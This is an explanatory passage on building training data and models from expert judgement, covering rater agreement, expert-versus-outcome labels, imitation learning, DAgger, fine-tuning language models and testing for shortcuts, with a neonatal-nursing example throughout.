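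A language model did all the scoring in the main results. Cho and colleagues compared its ranking of the replies with that of eight experienced tutors, and the correlation was 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters most for teaching. A model from another company gave similar results when it rescored the replies. But when GPT-4o was given the rules from conversations, its replies scored 0.675 points higher than the expert teachers' own. Either GPT-4o had surpassed the teachers it learned from, or the scores partly measured something other than teaching skill, and nobody tested whether pupils learned anything.

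General advice on correcting students, taken from two university websites, scored about as well overall as the rules from the conversations. But the rules from the conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, so they contained more than advice on being polite. The method also needs a capable model. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the rules it extracted did worse than the interview rules.

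The study is good evidence for recording what experts do as well as asking them about it. It is weaker evidence that experts cannot explain their thinking, because the rules from the interviews were a list of options to choose from, which a novice may find hard to use even if it describes expert thinking well.

### How many experts to ask

Raw agreement between experts can look better than it is. Suppose two nurses each call 10% of infants infected. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82% of cases, mostly healthy ones. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

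κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the nurses actually agree on 90% of cases, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the trial rounds at Novartis, κ between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32, while chemists who saw the same pair twice agreed with themselves at about 0.60. Some of the disagreement therefore came from individual chemists being inconsistent, but the chemists also had different preferences. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* also found different preferences when it fitted separate models to individual chemists, some of whom had clearly contrasting tastes in how a molecule's rings are arranged.

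If experts differed only by random error, the number to ask would be a matter of arithmetic. Let ρ be the reliability of one expert's ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between cases. The average of k experts then has a reliability of

kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was 0.269. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.525 for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings, which matches the reported figure. By the same formula, it would take about nine psychiatrists to pass 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability.

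More psychiatrists would not have solved the problem in this case, because the raters disagreed systematically, each applying a different standard. One of the eight qualities they rated was whether a reply made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the second gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2. The average of 3 reflects neither standard, and adding raters would only make that average more stable.

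Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such divisions are, and reliability also looks low when the replies are of similar quality. But the disagreement was largest for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where mistakes are most dangerous, and smallest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Asking the experts a better question would help more here than adding experts. For example, they could be asked whether a reply reminds the user that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check. The people responsible for the system can then decide openly, as a matter of policy, whether replies should include that reminder, instead of leaving the decision to an average.

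### What to do when experts disagree

Experts can disagree often without a few careless labellers being the cause. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a dataset in which 186 physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, but consistent differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the rate of disagreement.

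Missing context or ambiguous wording was a better predictor, multiplying the odds of disagreement among physicians by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing information therefore seems a better first step than adding more physicians, but most of the disagreement would remain, because missing context and unclear wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Personal standards may have mattered more among the psychiatrists because they graded broad qualities such as empathy, whereas each physician answered yes or no on one written criterion.

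Majority vote is the usual way to settle the cases that remain. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that this hides disagreement, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. Keeping only unanimous cases is worse, because it removes the hard ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports data in which five radiologists looked for a partly collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. All five saw it in 32 and all five ruled it out in 200, so keeping only unanimous cases would discard more than half the images.

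A majority can also miss errors that a more careful reader would catch. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), annotators looked for errors in AI-written medical text and medical experts reviewed their work. Most disagreements were over text that the annotators had accepted but the reviewers considered wrong. But two styles of expert review agreed poorly with each other, so a senior reviewer's decision is not necessarily correct either.

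Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined how disagreement between experts affects models trained on their labels in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive-care consultants graded the severity of the same 60 cases, using six measurements for each. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and applied all eleven models to 2,600 records from another dataset. The models agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, with an average κ of 0.26. Some of that disagreement must come from training on so few cases rather than from differences between the consultants.

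Models trained on the majority vote were consistently worse than the best available models. The best results usually came from first dropping the consultants whose labels a model could not reproduce, then combining the rest. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it could also exclude a consultant whose labels are hard to reproduce because she has learned a subtle pattern that 60 cases are too few to reveal. Asking consultants to grade some cases twice would help to distinguish this from inconsistency.

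Whatever rule a project chooses, it should store every individual answer along with who gave it, when, and what information they had. If it stores only the majority answer, a later team cannot recover the individual votes. Where well-informed experts still split 3–2, the model can learn the split and report the case as doubtful.

### The expert's call or the later outcome

So far the hospital has collected the nurses' opinions. It could instead label each infant with what happened next, as Goldberg recommended wherever good records of outcomes exist. A study of knee pain shows how much the choice of label can matter.

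Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from problems inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, without using the radiologists' grades, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%. The X-rays contained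 signs related to pain that the standard grade left out.

A network trained on the radiologists' grades would have learned to leave them out too, and it would have scored well on any test that used those grades as the reference answer. The choice of patients also mattered. When Pierson's team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's predictions explained much less of the gap than those of networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

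The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade, and the team could not determine which features of the knee it used. The result also needs confirmation in other groups of patients. Still, it shows that an expert's label can be the wrong target even when the experts apply their standard correctly.

Expert labels remain common largely because they are available. According to US National Academies slides on the knee study, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays matched to patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find. Some judgements, such as which of two honest replies is kinder, also have no later outcome to check them against. But early infection can be checked with a blood test, and the hospital should collect both the test result and the nurse's judgement. The cases where they differ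 show what the nurse misses and what she notices that the test does not.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcome labels also have a serious gap, because hospitals often learn the outcome only for patients on whom an expert chose to act. Suppose nurses assess 1,000 infants and send 100 for a blood test, which finds 40 infections. Another 10 infants have an infection that nobody suspects. If the hospital trains a model only on the tested infants, the training data has an infection rate of 40% when the true rate is 5%, and it includes no infants whom the nurses thought healthy. If the hospital instead counts every untested infant as healthy, it mislabels the 10 infants the nurses missed, and the model learns to miss similar infants.

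When the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied tested its breast ultrasound tool, the reference answer for most cases was one radiologist's opinion. Only some patients had had a biopsy, and the hospital had three-month follow-up only where a radiologist had recommended it. A manager there pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover that a negative result was wrong. A patient who never comes back may have recovered, or may have become worse and gone elsewhere.

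The knee study largely avoided the problem because it asked all its participants about their pain, whatever their doctors had decided. A hospital can similarly follow every infant for a few weeks to find most missed infections. It can also test a small random sample of the infants whom nobody suspects of having an infection, if the parents agree and the test is safe enough. If infants are assigned to nurses more or less by chance, the hospital can also use differences between nurses, because a nurse who orders more tests reveals outcomes for some infants whom her colleagues would not have tested. This method doesn't reveal outcomes for infants whom no nurse would test.

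Treatment can also make outcome-based labels misleading. If a nurse raises the alarm early and antibiotics work, the infant goes home well, and a label based on that outcome would count her correct warning as a false alarm. The label should instead come from a blood sample taken before the first dose.

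## Training a model on expert judgement

How the hospital trains a model on its nurses' judgements depends on their form and number. A program can fit labels directly but has to convert comparisons into scores. Recorded actions are harder to learn from, because a model's actions change the situations it has to handle next.

### Learning from a few hundred labels

Materials Expert-AI is an attempt to learn from a small set of expert labels. In *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*, Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2023) try to "bottle" the intuition of specialists who search for topological semimetals. These are crystals in which two of the energy bands open to electrons cross along a line, which gives them unusual electronic properties. Confirming that a crystal is a topological semimetal normally takes a detailed analysis of its band structure, a chart of the energies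 its electrons can have.

Some of the specialists had found a shortcut for identifying topological semimetals among crystals that contain a flat square grid of atoms. They divided the distance between neighbouring atoms in the grid by the distance from the grid to the nearest atom outside it. A low value of this "tolerance factor" means the grid is relatively isolated, and such crystals are usually topological semimetals. The shortcut worked well except for values near 1, where some crystals are topological semimetals and others are not.

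The researchers assembled 879 compounds with such a grid and described each by 12 features. These included the two distances, the number of outer electrons, and electronegativity, which is how strongly an atom attracts the electrons it shares. The experts labeled each compound by comparing its band structure by eye with the pattern expected of a topological semimetal. If nobody had published one, they based the label on similar compounds.

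The model is not a neural network. Liu and colleagues considered neural networks inadequate here because the dataset was small, a network might overfit it, and the result would be hard to interpret. They used a Gaussian process, which predicts the label of a new compound from the labels of known ones and gives more weight to those that are more similar. During training, the program learns which differences between compounds matter. With only two features, and leaving out an overall scale, the formula for similarity would be

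similarity = exp[−½(m₁₁d₁² + 2m₁₂d₁d₂ + m₂₂d₂²)].

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between two compounds on the two features. The numbers m₁₁ and m₂₂ set how much each feature matters by itself, and m₁₂ sets how the two interact.

Suppose m₁₁ and m₂₂ are both 10 and m₁₂ is 8. If one compound is 0.3 higher than another on both features, their similarity is 0.20. If it is 0.3 higher on one feature and 0.3 lower on the other, their similarity is 0.84. The model treats the second pair as nearly equivalent because a rise in one feature offsets a fall in the other, as it would if the features were multiplied together. If m₁₂ were −8, the two similarities would swap, and the model would compare compounds by something more like the ratio of the two features.

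The real model has a 12-by-12 table of these numbers, M, which the researchers built as

M = LᵀL + Λ.

L is a table with 6 rows and 12 columns, and Λ adds a separate positive number for each feature. This structure reflects an assumption that the labels depend mostly on a few hidden combinations of features. The program adjusts the numbers to maximise a quantity that rises as the model agrees better with the labels and falls as it becomes more complex. Training took about eight minutes on one graphics processor.

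Five pairs of features interacted strongly. The two distances interacted negatively, which indicates a ratio, and that ratio is the tolerance factor. The other four pairs gave new descriptors, simple combinations of features that help to predict the label. One compares the spacing of the grid with the estimated size of its atoms. The other three involve electronegativity, and Liu and colleagues link them to hypervalency, a kind of bonding in which more than two atoms share electrons. Nobody had connected hypervalency to these semimetals before.

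When the researchers repeatedly trained the model on four-fifths of the compounds and tested it on the rest, it matched about 98% of the labels. The best cut-offs on the tolerance factor alone matched about 94%, and cut-offs on the new size ratio matched 96.4%.

The new descriptors also exposed mistakes in the labels. When the researchers plotted the tolerance factor against one of them, the two kinds of compound separated sharply, with 44 compounds on the wrong side. The researchers calculated new band structures for 29 of these and judged the other 15 from similar compounds. They then corrected the labels, although the preprint reports 48 corrections, which does not match the 44 outliers. This is a good use of a model trained on expert labels because it shows experts which cases are most worth rechecking, although it cannot find mistakes that the model has learned to repeat.

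### What the experts had already put in

The experts made the tolerance factor much easier for the model to find, although Liu and colleagues say it found the factor "without prior knowledge". Nobody told the program to divide one distance by the other, but the experts included both distances among only 12 features. They also limited the data to compounds with a square grid, where they knew the ratio was useful. The data grew out of the set compiled for *The role of delocalized chemical bonding in square-net-based topological semimetals* (2020), an earlier paper on the tolerance factor.

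The experts' knowledge of chemistry also affected which compounds the model learned from. The first trials used all the compounds and showed no strong interactions. The researchers then sorted the compounds into four groups by structure and trained on two of the groups, which produced the stable results they report. They had chemical reasons for this, but choosing the data after the first trials failed makes the final pattern less surprising.

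Twelve features form 66 pairs, so five pairs drawn at random would include the pair of distances about 8% of the time. The rediscovery is therefore more than luck. But the tolerance factor alone separates the compounds so well that any competent method given those two distances should find it. The rediscovery is a useful check that the method works, but weak evidence that it can extract knowledge experts cannot state, because the experts had already worked out the tolerance factor from assumptions about chemical bonding and published it. The link to hypervalency is more impressive, because they had not stated it.

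The 98% figure may also overstate the model's accuracy. The experts labelled some compounds by analogy with their closest relatives, and a Gaussian process predicts in much the same way, so it would easily match those labels even where the analogy was wrong. In the journal version, Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2025) report a harder test on a different family of crystals. A model trained only on square-grid compounds correctly classified topological insulators (a related kind of material) that have the same structure as rock salt.

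Experts therefore contributed much of their expertise to Materials Expert-AI by choosing the features and compounds. This fits Dawes's view that experts are good at knowing what to look for. A hospital with labelled records for 900 infants could try the same method, but its success would depend on the nurses choosing the right dozen signs to record.

### Turning comparisons into scores

If a nurse has compared pairs of infants instead of labelling them, the usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a score s, and the probability that the expert prefers item i to item j is

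P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

If one molecule scores 2 and another scores 1, a chemist should choose the first about 73% of the time. A lead of 2 points raises this to 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Elo ratings in chess and Go work the same way on a different scale, where a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning.

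Training starts with rough scores and corrects them after each answer. Suppose molecule A has a score of 0.5 and molecule B has 0.2. The formula gives A a 57% chance of being chosen, but the chemist picks B. The program then lowers A's score and raises B's by the same amount, which is the step size times 0.57. With a step size of 0.1, A falls to about 0.44 and B rises to about 0.26. If the chemist had picked A, the scores would have moved apart by less, because the model had already given that choice the higher probability.

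Chemists' answers can contradict each other. A chemist may prefer molecule A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can match all three choices, and the best fit then gives the three molecules equal scores.

Choung and colleagues used this formula in their study of medicinal chemists at Novartis, though they described it in terms of chess ratings. They trained a neural network to calculate each molecule's score from counts of its small fragments and other computed properties, so it can also score molecules that no chemist has seen. In each comparison, the same network scores both molecules, and training adjusts its weights until the difference in scores predicts the chemist's choice.

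In the main rounds, each pair went to only one chemist, and the researchers treated all 35 as a single judge. Disagreement between chemists therefore limits how well any model can do. In the first trial round, two chemists chose the same molecule about 70% of the time (κ = 0.40). At that level of agreement, even a perfect model of the majority's preference would predict a randomly chosen chemist's answer for between 70% and 82% of pairs. The figure would be lower if the disagreement was concentrated in a few pairs and higher if it was spread evenly. A single score also blends different tastes and may not describe any one chemist well. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, size mattered most to one chemist and polarity to another.

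The network learned something that standard measures miss. Its scores correlated only weakly, never above about 0.4, with the molecular properties that chemists routinely compute. It also gave poor scores to some molecules that had passed Novartis's written filters. Choung and colleagues agreed that these molecules looked unattractive, often for reasons that would be hard to write as a rule, but this was their own opinion after seeing the scores, so it is suggestive at most.

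In another test, the network separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had generated by systematically combining atoms. It did this much better than a standard measure of drug-likeness. However, the approved drugs were much larger than the generated molecules, and when the researchers removed the larger drugs, the standard measure could also separate the two groups. Part of the network's advantage therefore came from how it and the standard measure treat size.

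The scores became unreliable when the researchers used them as a target. They had a program invent molecules with better and better scores, but had to stop it near the edge of the range of scores in the training data because beyond that it produced odd or chemically invalid molecules. The network had learned from comparisons of ordinary molecules and had no basis for judging these, so a program that searches for extreme scores will tend to find the network's mistakes.

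*The Chemical Imitation Game* objects more broadly that chemists' intuition involves more than recognising patterns. An experienced chemist also considers whether a molecule can be made cheaply, how the body will break it down, and whether it is new enough to patent, and training data contain only part of that knowledge. The objection applies strongly to the Novartis study, because the model could learn the chemists' first impressions from their quick choices, but not what they would decide after investigating. Novartis uses the scores to shorten lists of molecules that are too long for anyone to read, which is a sensible use of first impressions.

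### Copying moves in Go and chess

Imitation learning trains a model on records of situations and what an expert did in each. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began this way. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, took 30 million positions from games on an online server. They trained a neural network to give each legal move a probability, adjusting its weights to make the human's move more likely. On new positions, its top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, often including several good ones, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake.

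DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself, raising the probability of the moves it made in games it won and lowering the probability of those it made in games it lost. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only copied people. But the full AlphaGo program also looked ahead through possible continuations, and the copying network worked better for choosing which moves to examine. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the network trained by self-play concentrates on the single best one.

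Human games later proved unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) started with random play and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. This was possible because a computer can play millions of games at no risk and the rules always determine who won. A hospital can't experiment on infants in this way. Expert data are most useful where trial and error would be dangerous or where there is no other way to score the result.

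AlphaGo also shows how easily a project can overestimate the size of its dataset. Silver and colleagues trained another network to predict the winner from a position. When they used every position from complete human games, its error was 0.19 on the training data but 0.37 on new games. Successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised how particular games ended. They fixed this by taking one position from each of 30 million self-play games, and the two errors became almost equal (0.226 and 0.234). Similarly, a hundred hourly records of one infant provide far less information than one record from each of a hundred infants.

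The Maia chess models instead aim to predict the moves people will make, including their mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. The players' ratings ran from about 1100 to 1900 on a site where the average was 1525, so most were ordinary players rather than experts. The best network matched 52.9% of players' moves in its best rating band. Leela, a program modelled on AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, matched at most 46%, and Stockfish, then the computer world champion, matched at most 41%.

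Each Maia network predicted players best at or near the level it had trained on. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish by limiting how far it looked ahead, every version still matched stronger players better than weaker ones. Weakening an engine to a beginner's level evidently doesn't make it play like a beginner. Letting Maia look ahead made it 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people's moves, while giving it the preceding moves improved its accuracy by about 3 points.

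More recent networks predict human moves more accurately. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia models matched 51.6%. They attribute much of the progress to a design that represents each square of the board separately and learns how squares relate as the position changes.

Copying one person requires much more data from that person, unless the model can also use data from similar people. *Matilda* (2026) reviews the attempts so far. Adapting the chess model Maia to an individual player raised its match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games, the unadapted model was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games because it starts from a profile based on other players. A hospital that wants to copy its best nurse should therefore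 probably start with a model of many nurses and adjust it. However, the chess models were trained on millions of games before being adapted to an individual player, and no single hospital has a comparable amount of data.

### How copying errors compound

When a model only labels cases, a mistake on one infant has no effect on the next, but a model that acts changes the situations it has to deal with. If it steers a car slightly off the road, it faces a view that the expert driver never saw, so the driver never demonstrated what to do there. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the road.

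Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let ε be the model's error rate in situations that the expert reaches, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no consequences, a model with a 1% error rate would make about Tε = 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake in 100 steps. If they do have consequences, the guarantee is much weaker. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, plain copying can cost up to

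T²ε

more than the expert would incur. For 1% and 100 steps this is 100, which is no guarantee at all, because it allows the model to be wrong at every step.

A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and then gets every later step wrong. The chance that step t is wrong is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Over 100 steps, these chances add up to an average of about 37 wrong steps, compared with 1 if the model recovered after each mistake. With a 0.1% chance of error, the average is 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length here nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps, because a longer task gives the model more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps after it.

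Better copying of the same demonstrations reduces ε but leaves the square in place. The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's answers in the situations where the model ends up:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first model learns from the recording.
2. The model performs the task, and the program records every situation it reaches.
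3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new model.
5. The cycle repeats, and the developers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

A driving model trained this way sees what the road looks like from the verge, along with the expert's instruction to steer back. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most

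uTε + a constant.

u is the most damage a single mistake could do if the expert took over straight afterwards. If an expert driver could always limit the damage to the equivalent of three bad steps, u is 3. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the main term is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3, compared with a bound of 100 for plain copying.

This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a single wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again of order T²ε. The improvement also depends on the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, which is what ε now means. These situations may be harder than the expert's, so an error rate of 1% on the original demonstrations could be 5% here, which would raise the main term to 15.

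DAgger also requires a great deal of the expert's time and a safe place for the model to make mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested it on video games, where a crash harms no one. The hospital could not let a half-trained model decide on treatment in a neonatal ward to see where it went wrong. Running the model silently beside the nurses would not be enough either, because the nurses' decisions would still determine what happened to the infants, and no one would see what the model's own mistakes led to. The hospital would need a realistic simulation, or a nurse who could take over before a mistake did harm.

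### Tuning language models on expert data

Language models can learn from demonstrations, comparisons and labels, and all three raise problems already seen with games and molecules. A language model begins as a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To teach it a tutor's way of replying, developers continue this training on replies that expert tutors wrote. At each token, the program adjusts the weights to make the expert's next token more likely, as AlphaGo's first network learned to make the human's next move more likely. If the model gives the first three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their joint probability is 0.1, and training raises it.

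During this training the model always sees the expert's previous words, but in use it has to continue from its own. Ross and colleagues give a formula for an extreme case of this problem, in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous one. A model with a 1% error rate in training would make about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items when relying on its own output. Language models usually recover from mistakes better than that, but a tutoring model that misreads a pupil's first answer can still lead the conversation somewhere no expert tutor would have taken it.

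Developers therefore also collect expert judgements of the model's own replies, following the same idea as DAgger. The expert may correct a reply or choose the better of two. With comparisons, a common approach is to train a second network to score replies using the Bradley-Terry formula, then adjust the language model to write replies that score higher. As with the Novartis team's invented molecules, if this adjustment goes too far, the model will produce replies that score well but that an expert would not like. The usual precaution is to penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting version.

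Experts can rarely supply more than a few thousand examples, while a language model has billions of weights. One solution is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, or about 6.6 million numbers, a "rank-16" adapter adds the product of two thin tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, which together contain only 81,920 numbers. Training so few numbers requires less computing power and limits how much the model can change. Another option is to skip training and put the experts' rules into the model's instructions, as Cho and colleagues did with the rules from tutors' replies.

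Training all of a model's weights has also become practical. For *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) adapted a Google language model to make quick judgements, such as whether two facts in a document conflict or whether an action can be undone. They trained 7.09 billion weights on a single graphics processor in about 85 hours. Bongard gives a probability to each option it is offered instead of writing out an answer, and its training rewards accurate probabilities. Such a model can learn a split among experts directly. If three of five nurses say "infected", the target is 0.6.

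Bongard covers many kinds of decision and does not copy the experts of any one profession, so it is useful here mainly as an example of how to order training. The first stage used questions with known answers. The second taught the model to represent material with the same meaning in a similar way, and its accuracy on reworded questions rose from 75.7% to 85.9%. Before the second stage, the model had evidently relied too much on exact wording. A model trained on nurses' notes could have the same weakness if each case appears in only one nurse's phrasing.

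In the last stage, Ding and colleagues trained the model to predict the results of actions in simulated environments, where a program could compute them. Accuracy on a fixed set of these predictions rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. Training on judgements first and outcomes afterwards could work for the hospital too, with blood-test results in place of the simulation, though the trained system would no longer be purely a model of the judge.

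## Testing what the model has learned

The obvious way to test a model trained on a nurse's labels is to count how often its answers match hers on new infants. The result is hard to interpret because some of the mismatches will be her mistakes.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose two nurses can each tell whether an infant is infected 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on

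0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of the cases, or 68%. A model that is always right agrees with either nurse 80% of the time, because it differs from her whenever she is wrong.

| Who is compared with the nurse | Agreement with her | Correct about the infants |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of her | 100% | 80% |
| A model that is always right | 80% | 100% |
| The other nurse | 68% | 80% |

The copy ranks first by agreement, although it is no better than the other nurse at finding infections. If a model is right with probability a and its mistakes are independent of the nurse's, it agrees with her on 0.2 + 0.6a of the cases. Agreement of 74% then means that the model is right 90% of the time. Agreement can't exceed 80% under these assumptions, so a model that reaches 85% has probably learned some of her mistakes.

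These calculations depend on the nurses making mistakes independently. Nurses who trained on the same ward may overlook the same early form of infection, which makes them agree more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. If two nurses are each right 80% of the time but agree on 82% of cases, the calculation would wrongly put each nurse's accuracy at 90%.

The average of many judges' ratings is a better reference answer than one judge's rating, and it allows a fairer comparison between models and people. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well models predict people's ratings of foods. It compares each of 627 untrained tasters with the average of the others. The median taster ranked pairs of products in the same order as that average 65.0% of the time. The consistency between two halves of the panel was 82.5%, which *TasteBench* treats as the approximate ceiling for any model. The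 best model scored 66.1% on the same pairs, about the same as the median taster and well below the ceiling.

### Unseen cases and unfamiliar ones

The hospital should first test the model on infants whose records were not used in training, which means putting all of an infant's records in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model can score well by recognising individual infants rather than signs of infection, much as AlphaGo's network memorised how particular games ended. A good score on this test shows that the model works on cases like its training data, but not which features of those cases it relies on.

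A harder test uses cases from another hospital, or of another kind. In the materials study, Liu and colleagues applied their model, trained on square-grid compounds, to topological insulators with the structure of rock salt, and it classified them correctly. A rule that worked only because of a quirk in the square-grid data would probably have failed on these compounds. The strength of this evidence depends on how many ordinary rock-salt compounds the model correctly rejected, since a model that called everything topological would also find all the insulators.

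A model may fail on unfamiliar cases because it relied on something peculiar to its training data, or because the signs mean something different in the new setting, as some signs of infection do in adults and newborns. The hospital can tell which by giving its own nurses the same cases. If the nurses also do badly, the meaning of the signs has probably changed. If only the model does badly, it has not learned something that the nurses know.

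### Removing a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the skill the model is supposed to learn. John Zech and five colleagues documented one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

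On new images from the same two institutions, the network scored a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it 93.1% of the time. On images from Indiana University's hospitals, the rate fell to 81.5%.

The likely reason is that the network had partly learned to recognise the hospital. When Zech's team trained a network to do only that, it identified the source of more than 99.9% of new images from each institution. Pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. A program that gave every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, without examining the lungs, would therefore have scored about 86% on the combined test.

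The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut. When they selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, the network performed consistently when moved to Indiana. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score rose on familiar hospitals, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence because they changed only how well the hospital predicted the disease. It also shows that the ordinary test on unseen cases can mislead, since the shortcut raised the network's score there.

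A team that suspects a shortcut can remove it from the test. For pneumonia, the team can compare sick and healthy patients only within the same hospital, so that knowing the hospital doesn't help the model. In the neonatal unit, staff may move infants they are worried about to cots near the nurses' station, so a model that sees the cot number could learn to predict staff worry from location. The hospital should check the model's scores for healthy infants in those cots and infected infants elsewhere. These tests only work for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, so testing at a new site is still necessary.

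The test can contain shortcuts too. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, examined a pilot test of 250 pairs of items that three human experts had compared. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program could have achieved that score by always choosing the first item. Another program could have scored 91.2% by using a clue in the file names. Shuffling the items and renaming the files solves both problems. But in the craft categories, the pairs were so easy that all five models scored 100% even after shuffling, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the test needs harder pairs.

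### Comparing the model with outcomes

When the model and the nurse differ, the hospital cannot tell which is right by measuring their agreement. It needs a reference answer that neither of them influenced, such as a blood sample taken from every infant in the test.

Only the disagreements affect the comparison, because identical answers are either both right or both wrong. Suppose the model and the nurse disagree on 80 of 1,000 infants, and the blood tests show that the model was right on 50 and the nurse on 30. The model is then 2 percentage points more accurate. If the two were equally good, the model would usually be right on about 31 to 49 of the 80, so 50 is just enough to suggest a real difference. A few hundred infants would usually yield too few disagreements to show which is more accurate.

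The outcomes of some judgements take years to arrive or can't be measured. Testers must then compare the model's judgements with experts' opinions, which can't show whether the model is better than the experts. Research is a good place to see how much this matters, because only some parts of it have measurable results.

### Tests of research judgement

Scientists often use the word "taste" for a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Experienced researchers find this sense hard to put into rules. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models share it by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

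Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. After the discussions, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least 2 points higher than the other, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

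Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would manage 77%. With 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.051,

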